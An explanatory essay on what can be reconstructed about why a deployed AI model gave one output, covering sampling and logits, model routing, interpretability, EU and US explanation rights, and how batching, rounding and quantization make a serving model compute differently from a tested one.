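# Explaining one output of a deployed AI model: what can be reconstructed and what cannot

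## What is being asked when someone asks why a model gave one output

An AI model computes an output from an input. The output may be a credit score, a warning on a medical scan, a paragraph of text or a command to another program. Developers mostly study such models in bulk, over thousands of test cases, but someone who was denied a loan, or a court or regulator investigating the denial, wants to know why this model produced this result on this occasion. A common view is that nobody can answer that question for a modern model, because of two separate obstacles. First, the operator may be unable to repeat the computation, because it kept too few records or because the copy of the model that served the request computes slightly different numbers from the copy its staff tested. Second, even an exact repetition only reproduces the output and doesn't explain it.

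In an invented case, a benefits authority uses a language model to label each application "eligible" or "not eligible". The model labels one application "not eligible", and the authority refuses the applicant. The authority then asks why the model gave that label.

### How a model arrives at an output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its fixed vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step the model scores every one as a candidate to come next. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through this step with numbers small enough to check by hand.

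Training sets the model's weights, a large collection of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. To score the candidates, the model makes one pass over the text so far, turning each token into a list of numbers and putting the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so that the list at the last position reflects the whole text. In the tutorial's example, "refund order please", a single attention operation at the last position gives 30.9% of its attention weight to "refund", 44.0% to "order" and 25.1% to "please".

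The model then compares that last list with a stored list for each candidate token. Say the last list is (1.0, 0.5) and the stored list for the candidate "lookup_order" is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This raw score is the token's logit. Three other candidates, "escalate_case", "ask_clarify" and "deny_request", get logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

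p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is a setting called temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. At T = 1, the four probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

If the text, the weights and the numerical conditions stay the same, the pass gives the same probabilities every time. Chance can enter when a separate piece of software, the decoder, selects a token. A greedy decoder takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at pieces of different sizes. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), most language models sample because greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text. The operator controls how random the selection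 is by setting the temperature. With the same four logits, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading candidate's probability to 86.9%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45.3%.

The software adds the selected token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one, so a single different token changes the input to every later step. A one-word label takes only a few steps. The operator can also block every token that would break a required format. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists this technique among the ordinary decoding choices. If the benefits model may write only one of its two labels, the first token at which the labels differ determines the outcome, and selecting "not" means a refusal.

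Many models that affect people's lives don't write text. A scoring model computes one number, such as an estimated risk of fraud, and the operator compares it with a threshold. For example, cases that score 0.60 or above go to an investigator, and the rest pass. There is usually no random sampling. A person chose the threshold, and any explanation of the result should include it, because a case that scores 0.61 gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.95. The distance between the score and the threshold is the margin. For a language model, the corresponding margin is the gap between the two highest logits.

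### What surrounds the model in a product

The words a user types are only part of what the model receives. The company behind a product writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. Its software may also search a database and paste in documents, add notes from earlier sessions, and list the tools that the model can call. Hydari and Iqbal treat the assembly of this material as a separate layer at which two runs can diverge. If the search returns a different document, the model gets a different input even when the user types the same request. After the model produces text, other software converts it into an action, checks the format, tries again if the check fails, and sometimes blocks the result. If the search in the benefits case fetched last year's income limit, that explains the refusal, and the error can be found without examining the model's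 internals.

The product may also choose which model answers. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a November 2026 description of a service for developers, explains how a router does this. The router first drops the models that cannot handle the tools or format a request needs. It then ranks the rest based on the system message, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, and picks one out of more than 40, depending on whether the customer wants quality, low cost or a balance.

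Safety checks can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's apps, automatic classifiers examine every request to its Fable models and may pass a flagged one to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check stored memory, web results and files, so a passage the user never typed can cause the switch. ChatGPT may change models for a reason unrelated to the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers on one plan move automatically to an older model when they use up their weekly allowance for the top one.

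Users can easily miss all this. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people took it for a single model, but it was several models behind a router. Microsoft and Anthropic now label each of these responses with the name of the model that answered, so anyone who kept the response with its label can tell which model produced it.

### Why "decision path" misleads

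People who want an explanation often ask for the model's decision path. The phrase suits a decision tree, a kind of model that puts each case through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above the limit and, if not, whether she has lived in the country for two years. Each case follows one path from top to bottom, which anyone can read, so a person can check or challenge each intermediate decision separately (AIhub, 2020). Decision trees are less accurate, however, at least on hard material. The same article reports that they trail neural networks by up to 40% on image datasets.

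Even in a decision tree, the path to an output can include more than the reason for it. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that a path can be far longer than the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result, and most trees in its experiments had paths with superfluous tests. For example, if a tree tests an applicant's age first and her savings second, but everyone with large savings is refused whatever their age, the path for a refused applicant with large savings includes her age even though it made no difference.

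Current language models are neural networks, which have no branch to read off as the reason for an output, as a decision tree does. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes a standard layer as one where every input goes to all of the units and the quantities inside typically have no interpretation of their own. A logit is thus the sum of many contributions, some raising it and some lowering it, and no single one is the route that the computation took. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, say that a particular decision of a network is hard to explain because the network spreads what it has learned over many units in many layers. They trained a tree to imitate the network, because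 a tree's prediction can be explained by listing the tests along its path. But that list describes the tree, and the network may have reached the same answer in some other way.

Hydari and Iqbal object to the phrase "reasoning path" on similar grounds. A standard pass through a language model applies the same layers in the same order to any text, without trying alternatives and keeping the best. Some large models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, which an engineer could record, but the adding-up within each sub-network is the same. Some products do run a search, in which the model makes several attempts and one is selected, but the software around the model carries it out. The step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer looks most like a path, but it consists of tokens produced one at a time like all the others, and whether it describes the computation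 behind the answer needs to be tested.

An engineer who has the model and the exact input can list every multiplication and sum between the input and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They also think it is typically a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. For example, a full trace would prove that a benefits model produced "not eligible" from a given text, but it would not show the applicant whether her savings, her address or a misread date led to the refusal.

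Researchers disagree about how much shorter an honest account could be. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that understanding requires a compact description and that many networks may not have one. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short list of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well carries the complexity of the game in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that researchers could inspect every number in such a network and still not be able to say how it chose one move over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the general methods a network learns once someone finds the right description, and they concede that their field depends on this being true. Lillicrap and Kording's argument, however, concerns a whole network over all the inputs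 it might receive. Explaining one output requires much less, and it may still be possible to describe how a network handled one benefits form even if nobody can summarise the whole network.

### Three questions and a random draw

Someone who asks "Why did the model say that?" may want any of three things, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

*What ran?* is a factual question about the serving model, meaning the copy and set-up that answered the real request. The answer covers which model ran, with what instructions, documents and settings, and on what hardware. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2022) distinguishes knowledge of an algorithm, knowledge of the code that realises it, and knowledge of how the code ran on particular hardware and data. She calls the last "run transparency". Her example, as *Contextual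 Trust* (2023) recounts it, is a cosmic ray that corrupts a sensitive detector, a fault that studying the algorithm would not reveal. Publishing a model's code and weights does not supply run transparency. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) takes from Creel the point that the useful form of transparency depends on the task, and for a dispute over one output, knowledge of the run has to come first, because tests on the wrong model would not explain that output.

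*Which inputs made the difference?* The authority wants to know which changes to the input would have changed the label. The input includes the facts on the form, as well as the instructions and retrieved rules, which the applicant never saw. One can look for an answer by changing the input and running the model again, without access to its internals.

Someone who asks why a model gave one output may want to know what happened inside the model. Suppose the label changes when someone changes the applicant's postcode. The model may have used the postcode to check a residence rule, or it may have learned a link between that district and failed claims from its training data. The label would change in either case, so a lawyer could not tell from the change alone which had happened, though the difference would matter a great deal to her. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually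 produced the output. A plausible explanation based on residence rules could match every input and output the authority has on file and still be false.

Sampling adds a fourth element, the random draw, which belongs to none of these questions. If the invented model gives "not eligible" a logit of 1.2 and "eligible" a logit of 1.0, at temperature 1 and with no other label allowed, the probabilities are about 55% and 45%. A draw of 0.31 falls below 0.55, so the applicant is refused; a draw of 0.80 would have made her eligible. Out of a hundred people with identical applications, about 45 would get the benefit. The form, the prompt and the weights together explain the 55 to 45 odds, but no property of the applicant or the prompt explains why she was refused rather than found eligible.

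Computers generally make such draws with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, so an operator who logged the seed and the settings may be able to recover the 0.31. Recovering it completes the record of what ran, but gives the applicant nothing in her file to correct or contest. When a model writes a page of reasoning before its label, there are hundreds of draws, and an early one can affect everything after it. Someone also chooses how much chance affects the output. At a temperature of 0.1, the same two logits give a refusal 88% of the time. Greedy decoding involves no draw, so the refusal is certain as long as the logits stay the same. But the margin between them is only 0.2, so a small numerical difference between two machines could in principle reverse the result.

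## What the law lets people and regulators demand

How much an operator has to find out depends on who is asking and under which rule. If the refused applicant in the invented benefits case lives in the European Union, she can invoke Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The two rights overlap but require slightly different answers. A regulator investigating the authority has other powers, and American lenders must follow an older and more specific rule.

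### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies to decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes the listed uses. They include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and AI used to score credit, price life and health insurance, select job applicants and triage emergency patients. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure.

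Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision that has legal effects on her, or affects her to a similar degree, if she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this last condition depends on her own view, she can ask before proving any harm. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

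The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the provider is the one that develops it or puts it on the market. The benefits authority is the deployer, so it has to answer even if it rents the model from a software company and has never seen the weights. It is the right body to ask about how officials used the output, because it knows whether an official read the file or merely confirmed the label, and the software company probably doesn't.

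The second point can be easy or hard, depending on how the authority works, because the authority must explain its decision, not the model's output. Suppose an official checks an applicant's file because of the label, finds that her savings exceed the limit, and refuses her. The main elements are then the savings and the limit, and nobody needs to study the model. If the label alone determines the decision, the main elements are whatever in the input produced the label, and the authority has to identify them.

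Article 86 of the Act doesn't specify what information a company must provide, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a study for the same Austrian ministry. In February 2025 they found no case law on the article, only a first set of questions that a court had sent to the EU Court of Justice in a case about the company Yettel Bulgaria.

Scholars also disagree about which decisions the article covers. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, but the article itself uses only the phrase "on the basis of". Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for the broader reading, which covers any use that can substantially influence the outcome. They reason that the GDPR already covers decisions that a machine effectively makes alone, and that a legislature presumably doesn't pass a provision that adds nothing.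 Wendehorst has a stake in the question, because an earlier opinion of hers proposed wording for such a right and, at least indirectly, led the European Parliament to add the article in 2023. But the argument doesn't depend on her role, and it fits the text.

A second dispute concerns Article 6(3), which takes some systems out of the high-risk class, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. If a deployer could invoke this exception for its own use of a system, it could refuse an explanation by declaring that the model hadn't materially influenced the decision, which is what the applicant wants to check. As a compromise, Wendehorst and Dorffner propose that the right to an explanation should lapse if the system fell outside the high-risk class at the provider's level. A deployer of a high-risk system, under their proposal, couldn't avoid giving an explanation by claiming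 that it used the system only in a minor way.

Article 86 contains two exceptions. EU or national law may restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), takes the second exception to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. If so, Article 86 will matter most where a person takes a real part in the decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions tend not to cover those cases.

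### Whether the right already applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the article that sets the dates gives no separate date for it, so on a literal reading the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

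But Article 6, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, is in the postponed part. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that the Annex III list already exists and that the legislature named the sections it wanted to postpone. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities, and she could add that a deployer can explain a refusal without either. Her reading seems better, but the text doesn't settle the point.

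If she is right, deployers would have to give explanations more than a year before providers had to build systems that keep the records needed for those explanations. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), a summary by Luxembourg's industry federation for its members, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The wording isn't limited to Chapter III, so this exemption seems to cover Article 86 as well. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2029 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 if the provider first sold the same design in 2026. A provider that keeps replacing the model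 inside its product would lose the exemption sooner, though how soon depends on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the benefits applicant would be covered by then.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already lets a person subject to automated decision-making ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that it does.

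An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog's account of the case, reports that her credit score was good, which helps explain why she wanted to know more. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least by failing to explain properly why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce the ruling didn't know exactly what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

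According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The controller is the organisation that determines why and how personal data is used. Its description must let the person understand which of her data the controller used in the decision and how.

Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough to serve as an explanation. A scoring formula might multiply an applicant's income by one number, her age by another and her unpaid bills by a third. The formula contains the reason she was refused, but she would have to do the controller's work to extract it. A complete trace of a neural network's arithmetic would fail for the same reason, since it is far less readable than the formula. The Court's test doesn't require such a trace,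 though this is often what people have in mind when they call modern models unexplainable.

The Court suggested instead that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the Austrian case, she might have been told, "with one fewer late payment in the past year, you would have passed" (an invented example). Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations. The Court recommended this information but did not require it in every case or say that it would always be sufficient.

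Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets as a reason not to answer. The Court rejected national rules that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A controller that thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the competent regulator or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see.

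In this case the company that produced the score had to explain it, rather than the phone operator that turned the customer away. The ruling built on an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Wendehorst and Dorffner recount, the Court held in late 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it when choosing whether to sign a contract. Article 86 has no obvious equivalent. It gives a right against a deployer that takes a decision, and when one company runs the scoring system and another refuses the customer, it isn't clear that either counts as such a deployer.

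BEUC argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should carry over to Article 86, since both provisions use the word "meaningful" and both exist so that people can defend their rights. That seems likely, but the Court was interpreting the GDPR. The GDPR explanation is also limited to the use of personal data, whereas Article 86 covers the whole decision, including information that isn't about the applicant, such as an outdated income limit that the software retrieved from a database.

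### What a regulator can ask for

Regulators mostly have rights to material and access. These are easier to satisfy than a right to reasons, because a provider can comply in full without being able to explain a particular output. Since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, the Commission's AI Office has been able to issue binding information requests to providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. A provider that ignores such a request, gives misleading information or refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission uses these powers to check whether providers comply with the Act, not to act for an individual applicant who was refused, although it could ask for records of a particular output.

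Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights a separate way to request information and documents. The recitals to the Omnibus clarify that these requests go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and that it must respond without undue delay. The fundamental rights authorities also keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly.

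The Act grants its deepest access under Annex VII, which governs certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A notified body can require further tests, carry out its own and, where relevant, examine the data used to train and test the system. It can also access the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after exhausting all other reasonable means. An expert with the parameters could at least try to trace what happened inside the model, which the applicant cannot do. But among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently go through this procedure, and providers of credit-scoring and benefits systems check their own compliance.

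The deployer has to answer the person affected, but the provider understands the model, and the strongest rights to inspect it belong to bodies that don't handle individual complaints. The Act helps deployers somewhat by requiring the provider's technical documentation to describe the measures that help them interpret the system's output. Providers must also register their high-risk systems with a short description of the data used and the "operating logic". This description is the same for every applicant, so at most it gives an applicant an idea of what to ask.

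### The American rule on refused credit

US law has long taken a narrower approach to credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" is an acceptable reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or tell her what would have changed the result.

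The American notice is less informative than the answer the Court of Justice has in mind, but easier to check. The lender has to name the factors that counted most against the applicant, and anyone with the model and the applicant's file can test whether it named the right ones. A lender that uses a simple points system can read the factors off the scorecard, but one that uses a neural network needs a method for working out how much each input contributed, and different methods can give different answers.

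### Does the law ask the impossible?

Most of these rules require much less than an account of what happened inside the model, which is what critics usually take a right to an explanation to mean. An authority can describe the system's role from its own procedures, and it can list the data the system used if it kept the input. Regulators ask for documents, access and tests, which already exist or can be produced. To give a borrower the principal reasons for a decision, or to tell a customer what would have changed the result, an operator needs a model it can run again on altered inputs, but nobody has to interpret the model's internal values.

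An operator that can't answer such requests has usually kept too few records or no longer has the model that ran. The Austrian ruling against Dun & Bradstreet treated the failure to explain why information was unavailable as a fault in itself. The model's opacity would be a poor reason for not telling a customer which of her data the company had used.

The Court of Justice requires an account of how the controller used the person's data, but the meaning of "how" is unsettled. It could mean how the data affected the result, which one can measure from outside the model, or how the model processed the data, which is a research problem for large neural networks. The first reading is more plausible because the Court itself suggests telling the person how different data would have changed the result, and that describes only effects.

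Suppose, again, that a different postcode would have changed the benefits applicant's label. On the modest reading, the authority must tell her so, but it needn't establish what the model used the postcode for. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the content of a right to transparency follows from the right it serves, so someone entitled to correct errors must be able to see them, and someone protected against discrimination must be able to see which factors counted. BEUC also cites another judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice held that a person needs enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. Knowing that her postcode tipped the result is enough for the applicant to decide that. Proof of why it did so can wait for the proceedings that follow, where a judge or regulator can demand more.

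BEUC wants explanations to go further and help a consumer notice possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight, so that she can complain to a market surveillance authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse an explanation. Giving reasons for a refusal would take little effort and would stop companies from ignoring requests. Helping consumers notice breaches is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 86, which mentions the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer may not know how the provider validated its model, and one unfavourable decision is weak evidence of bias. Regulators can see many decisions and the documentation behind them, so they are better placed to find such faults.

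Hospes and colleagues describe companies struggling with these requests for practical reasons, rather than because answering is impossible. The employees who receive the requests often don't know how to handle them, especially when a law is new and has no guidelines. *A view from Brussels* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported in June that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, with a final version possibly ready by the end of the year.

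Neither Article 86 nor the Court's summary mentions chance. If the authority's model drew the label at random, with odds of 55 to 45, the draw was part of the procedure the authority applied, and it should presumably tell the applicant so. A "what if" statement would then describe a change in her odds. The authority could easily give this explanation, but it might struggle to defend drawing labels at random.

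The judgment's phrase "actually applied" also requires an account of the procedure as it ran on the serving model, which produced the applicant's refusal. If an authority changes the savings or postcode on her form and runs the copy of the model that its staff tested before launch, the result shows only what that copy would have done.

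## Why the serving model can compute something different from the evaluated one

The copy of the model that the benefits authority tested before launch and the copy that refused the applicant may have identical weights and still give her form different scores. A chip rounds nearly every result when it multiplies and adds, and the way it rounds affects the output. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, call everything that determines this arithmetic a "numerical execution contract", or more plainly, a numerical configuration. It covers each operation's input and output number formats, the precision of each product, and the order in which the chip adds the products. Two runs with the same weights and the same form but different configurations evaluate slightly different functions.

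### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation and keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine that keeps three decimal digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230, losing the 4. It loses a second 4 in the same way. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and stores 1,240.

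(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240

Real chips work in binary and keep more digits, though not many more when they run language models. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. Of the 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps 10 and BF16, which many operators use, keeps only 7, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just over half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to the 1 separately, each is less than half the gap, so the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

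A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero. Such rounding errors are not malfunctions, and there is usually no official order of addition.

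### How other people's requests change the result

A server usually processes requests in batches, because a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most of these models, is most efficient when it works on many at once. For each operation, the server runs a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the GPU's cores. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The applicant's logits can therefore depend on how busy the server was when her form arrived, even though the contents of other requests don't enter into her calculation.

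*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports several more ways the computation can change. Serving software picks kernels and their settings from quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The software also groups the additions differently if it processes 100 tokens of a request together and then 50 one by one, rather than all 150 together. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

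Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. Although temperature 0 involves no random draw, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

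The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the staff improved the attention kernel. The slowdown has since shrunk. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues reported batch-invariant serving that took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings, while the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

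The experiment also corrected a common explanation of why temperature 0 doesn't give repeatable answers, which is that the GPU adds up results from its parallel threads in the unpredictable order in which they finish. Thinking Machines quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation. Some kernels do behave this way, but the ones in a language model's ordinary pass generally don't. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, although many threads ran in parallel. The result changed when the company multiplied one row alone instead of as part of a batch of 2,048. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran 25 prompts twice in each of nine set-ups, and every set-up reproduced its own logits exactly.

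Even a perfect record of a run might not reproduce an output that depended on thread timing. But if the variation comes from the batch, an operator can in principle recreate the batch or use kernels whose results don't depend on it. The batch explanation is most secure for a model on one chip, because Thinking Machines left sums across several chips out of its analysis. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on the thread-timing explanation, since they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that temperature 0 removes sampling but not every source of variation, so a record meant for exact replay should include the batch policy.

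### Fewer bits

Operators also change the arithmetic on purpose, mostly to save money. Running a model in BF16 instead of FP32 halves the memory for each number. It rounds intermediate results, and it also rounds the weights if the developer published them in FP32, as with Zhang and Chu's smaller models. Their language models were published in BF16, so the weights did not change.

An operator may make such a change without knowing it. According to Zhang and Chu, the machine-learning library TensorFlow uses a format called TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA chips. TF32 rounds the numbers that enter each matrix multiplication to 10 binary digits but leaves the stored weights unchanged. The serving program vLLM automatically runs a model published in FP32 as FP16. A log entry reading "float32" may therefore describe how a file stores its numbers rather than how the chip multiplied them.

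Wu and Xu measured several of these changes separately. They gave 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the logits for the first token of each answer. Every set-up loaded the same weights, and only the 8-bit one rounded them further.

| What changed | Average of the largest shift in any logit |
|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.03 |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 |
| One request at a time to batches of 50, in BF16 | 0.28 |
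| One serving program to another, in BF16 | 0.28 |
| BF16 to 8-bit weights | 0.99 |
| Separate-step attention to fused attention, in BF16 | 2.08 |

The change in the last row affects only the arithmetic, not the weights, yet it moved the logits more than rounding every large weight matrix to 8 bits did. A fused attention kernel keeps its intermediate results in FP32, while the separate-step version rounds them to BF16. In FP32, switching between the two moved no logit by more than about 0.0001 in a typical case. These figures overstate the effect on a typical choice of token, because each is the largest shift among about 152,000 tokens, and the two leading tokens usually move less.

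Quantizing the weights lowers their precision below BF16 and does change the stored model. A common method divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, which the chip multiplies by a scale shared across the block. Two bits allow only four whole numbers, so many different weights become equal. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Most were quantized conversions of models that the developers had evaluated in their original form. Seven files, all low-bit conversions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although more precise versions of the same models worked.

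Patodiya rebuilt five of the broken files from the original weights and got the same numbers, so the fault lay in the rounding method rather than in a conversion or download error. For one model, Patodiya kept the bit level but used sample text to identify the most important weights and rounded those more carefully. At three bit levels, the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. A record that lists only "3-bit version of model X" could therefore describe a working model or a useless one. This finding is little evidence about 8-bit versions or large models, for which Patodiya found no such failures.

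Operators can also quantize the cache where a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it needn't compute them again. Storing this cache in fewer bits doesn't change the weights, but the model then computes every later token using rounded copies of those results. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes a system for reproducible serving, requires the cache to pass from one stage to the next without this conversion if outputs are to repeat exactly.

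The serving software can also convert the values computed inside the model to 8 bits without changing the weights. Other requests in the batch can then affect the result more directly. If the software sets one scale for the whole batch, an unusually large value in one request changes that scale and therefore how the values in the other requests are rounded. In one of Zhang and Chu's 8-bit set-ups, the decision about a person depended on the batch in which her record was processed.

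### Other chips, several chips and experts

The same weights can give different results on different types of chip. Serving software chooses different matrix kernels for different GPUs, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that manufacturers don't specify exactly how the specialised circuits inside GPUs add numbers. Batch invariance doesn't solve this. *BlockLock* guarantees identical logits only within one deployment, and it treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran one small model on two GPUs of the same architecture, with the same batch-invariant server and the same requests, and the tokens still differed in about 58% of calls, although the study's conclusions about accuracy were the same on both.

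The effect also occurs outside language models. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules such as proteins, on two generations of NVIDIA chip. Switching to the newer chip changed the top-ranked prediction in 20.7% of cases, about 11 percentage points more than recompiling the software on one chip did. The switch did not make the predictions less successful.

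A large model may not fit on one chip, so operators split it. Putting whole layers on different chips leaves the sums unchanged. Within one machine, however, operators usually use tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among the chips. The weights keep their values, but some sums now run across chips. One chip might add four terms as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two chips compute a + b and c + d and then combine them. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave one model the same competition problems on one, two, four and eight chips, and the outputs differed across all four arrangements. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they fix the order of addition within a chip but not the number of chips. Zhang and colleagues propose a fixed tree of additions that every arrangement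 has to follow.

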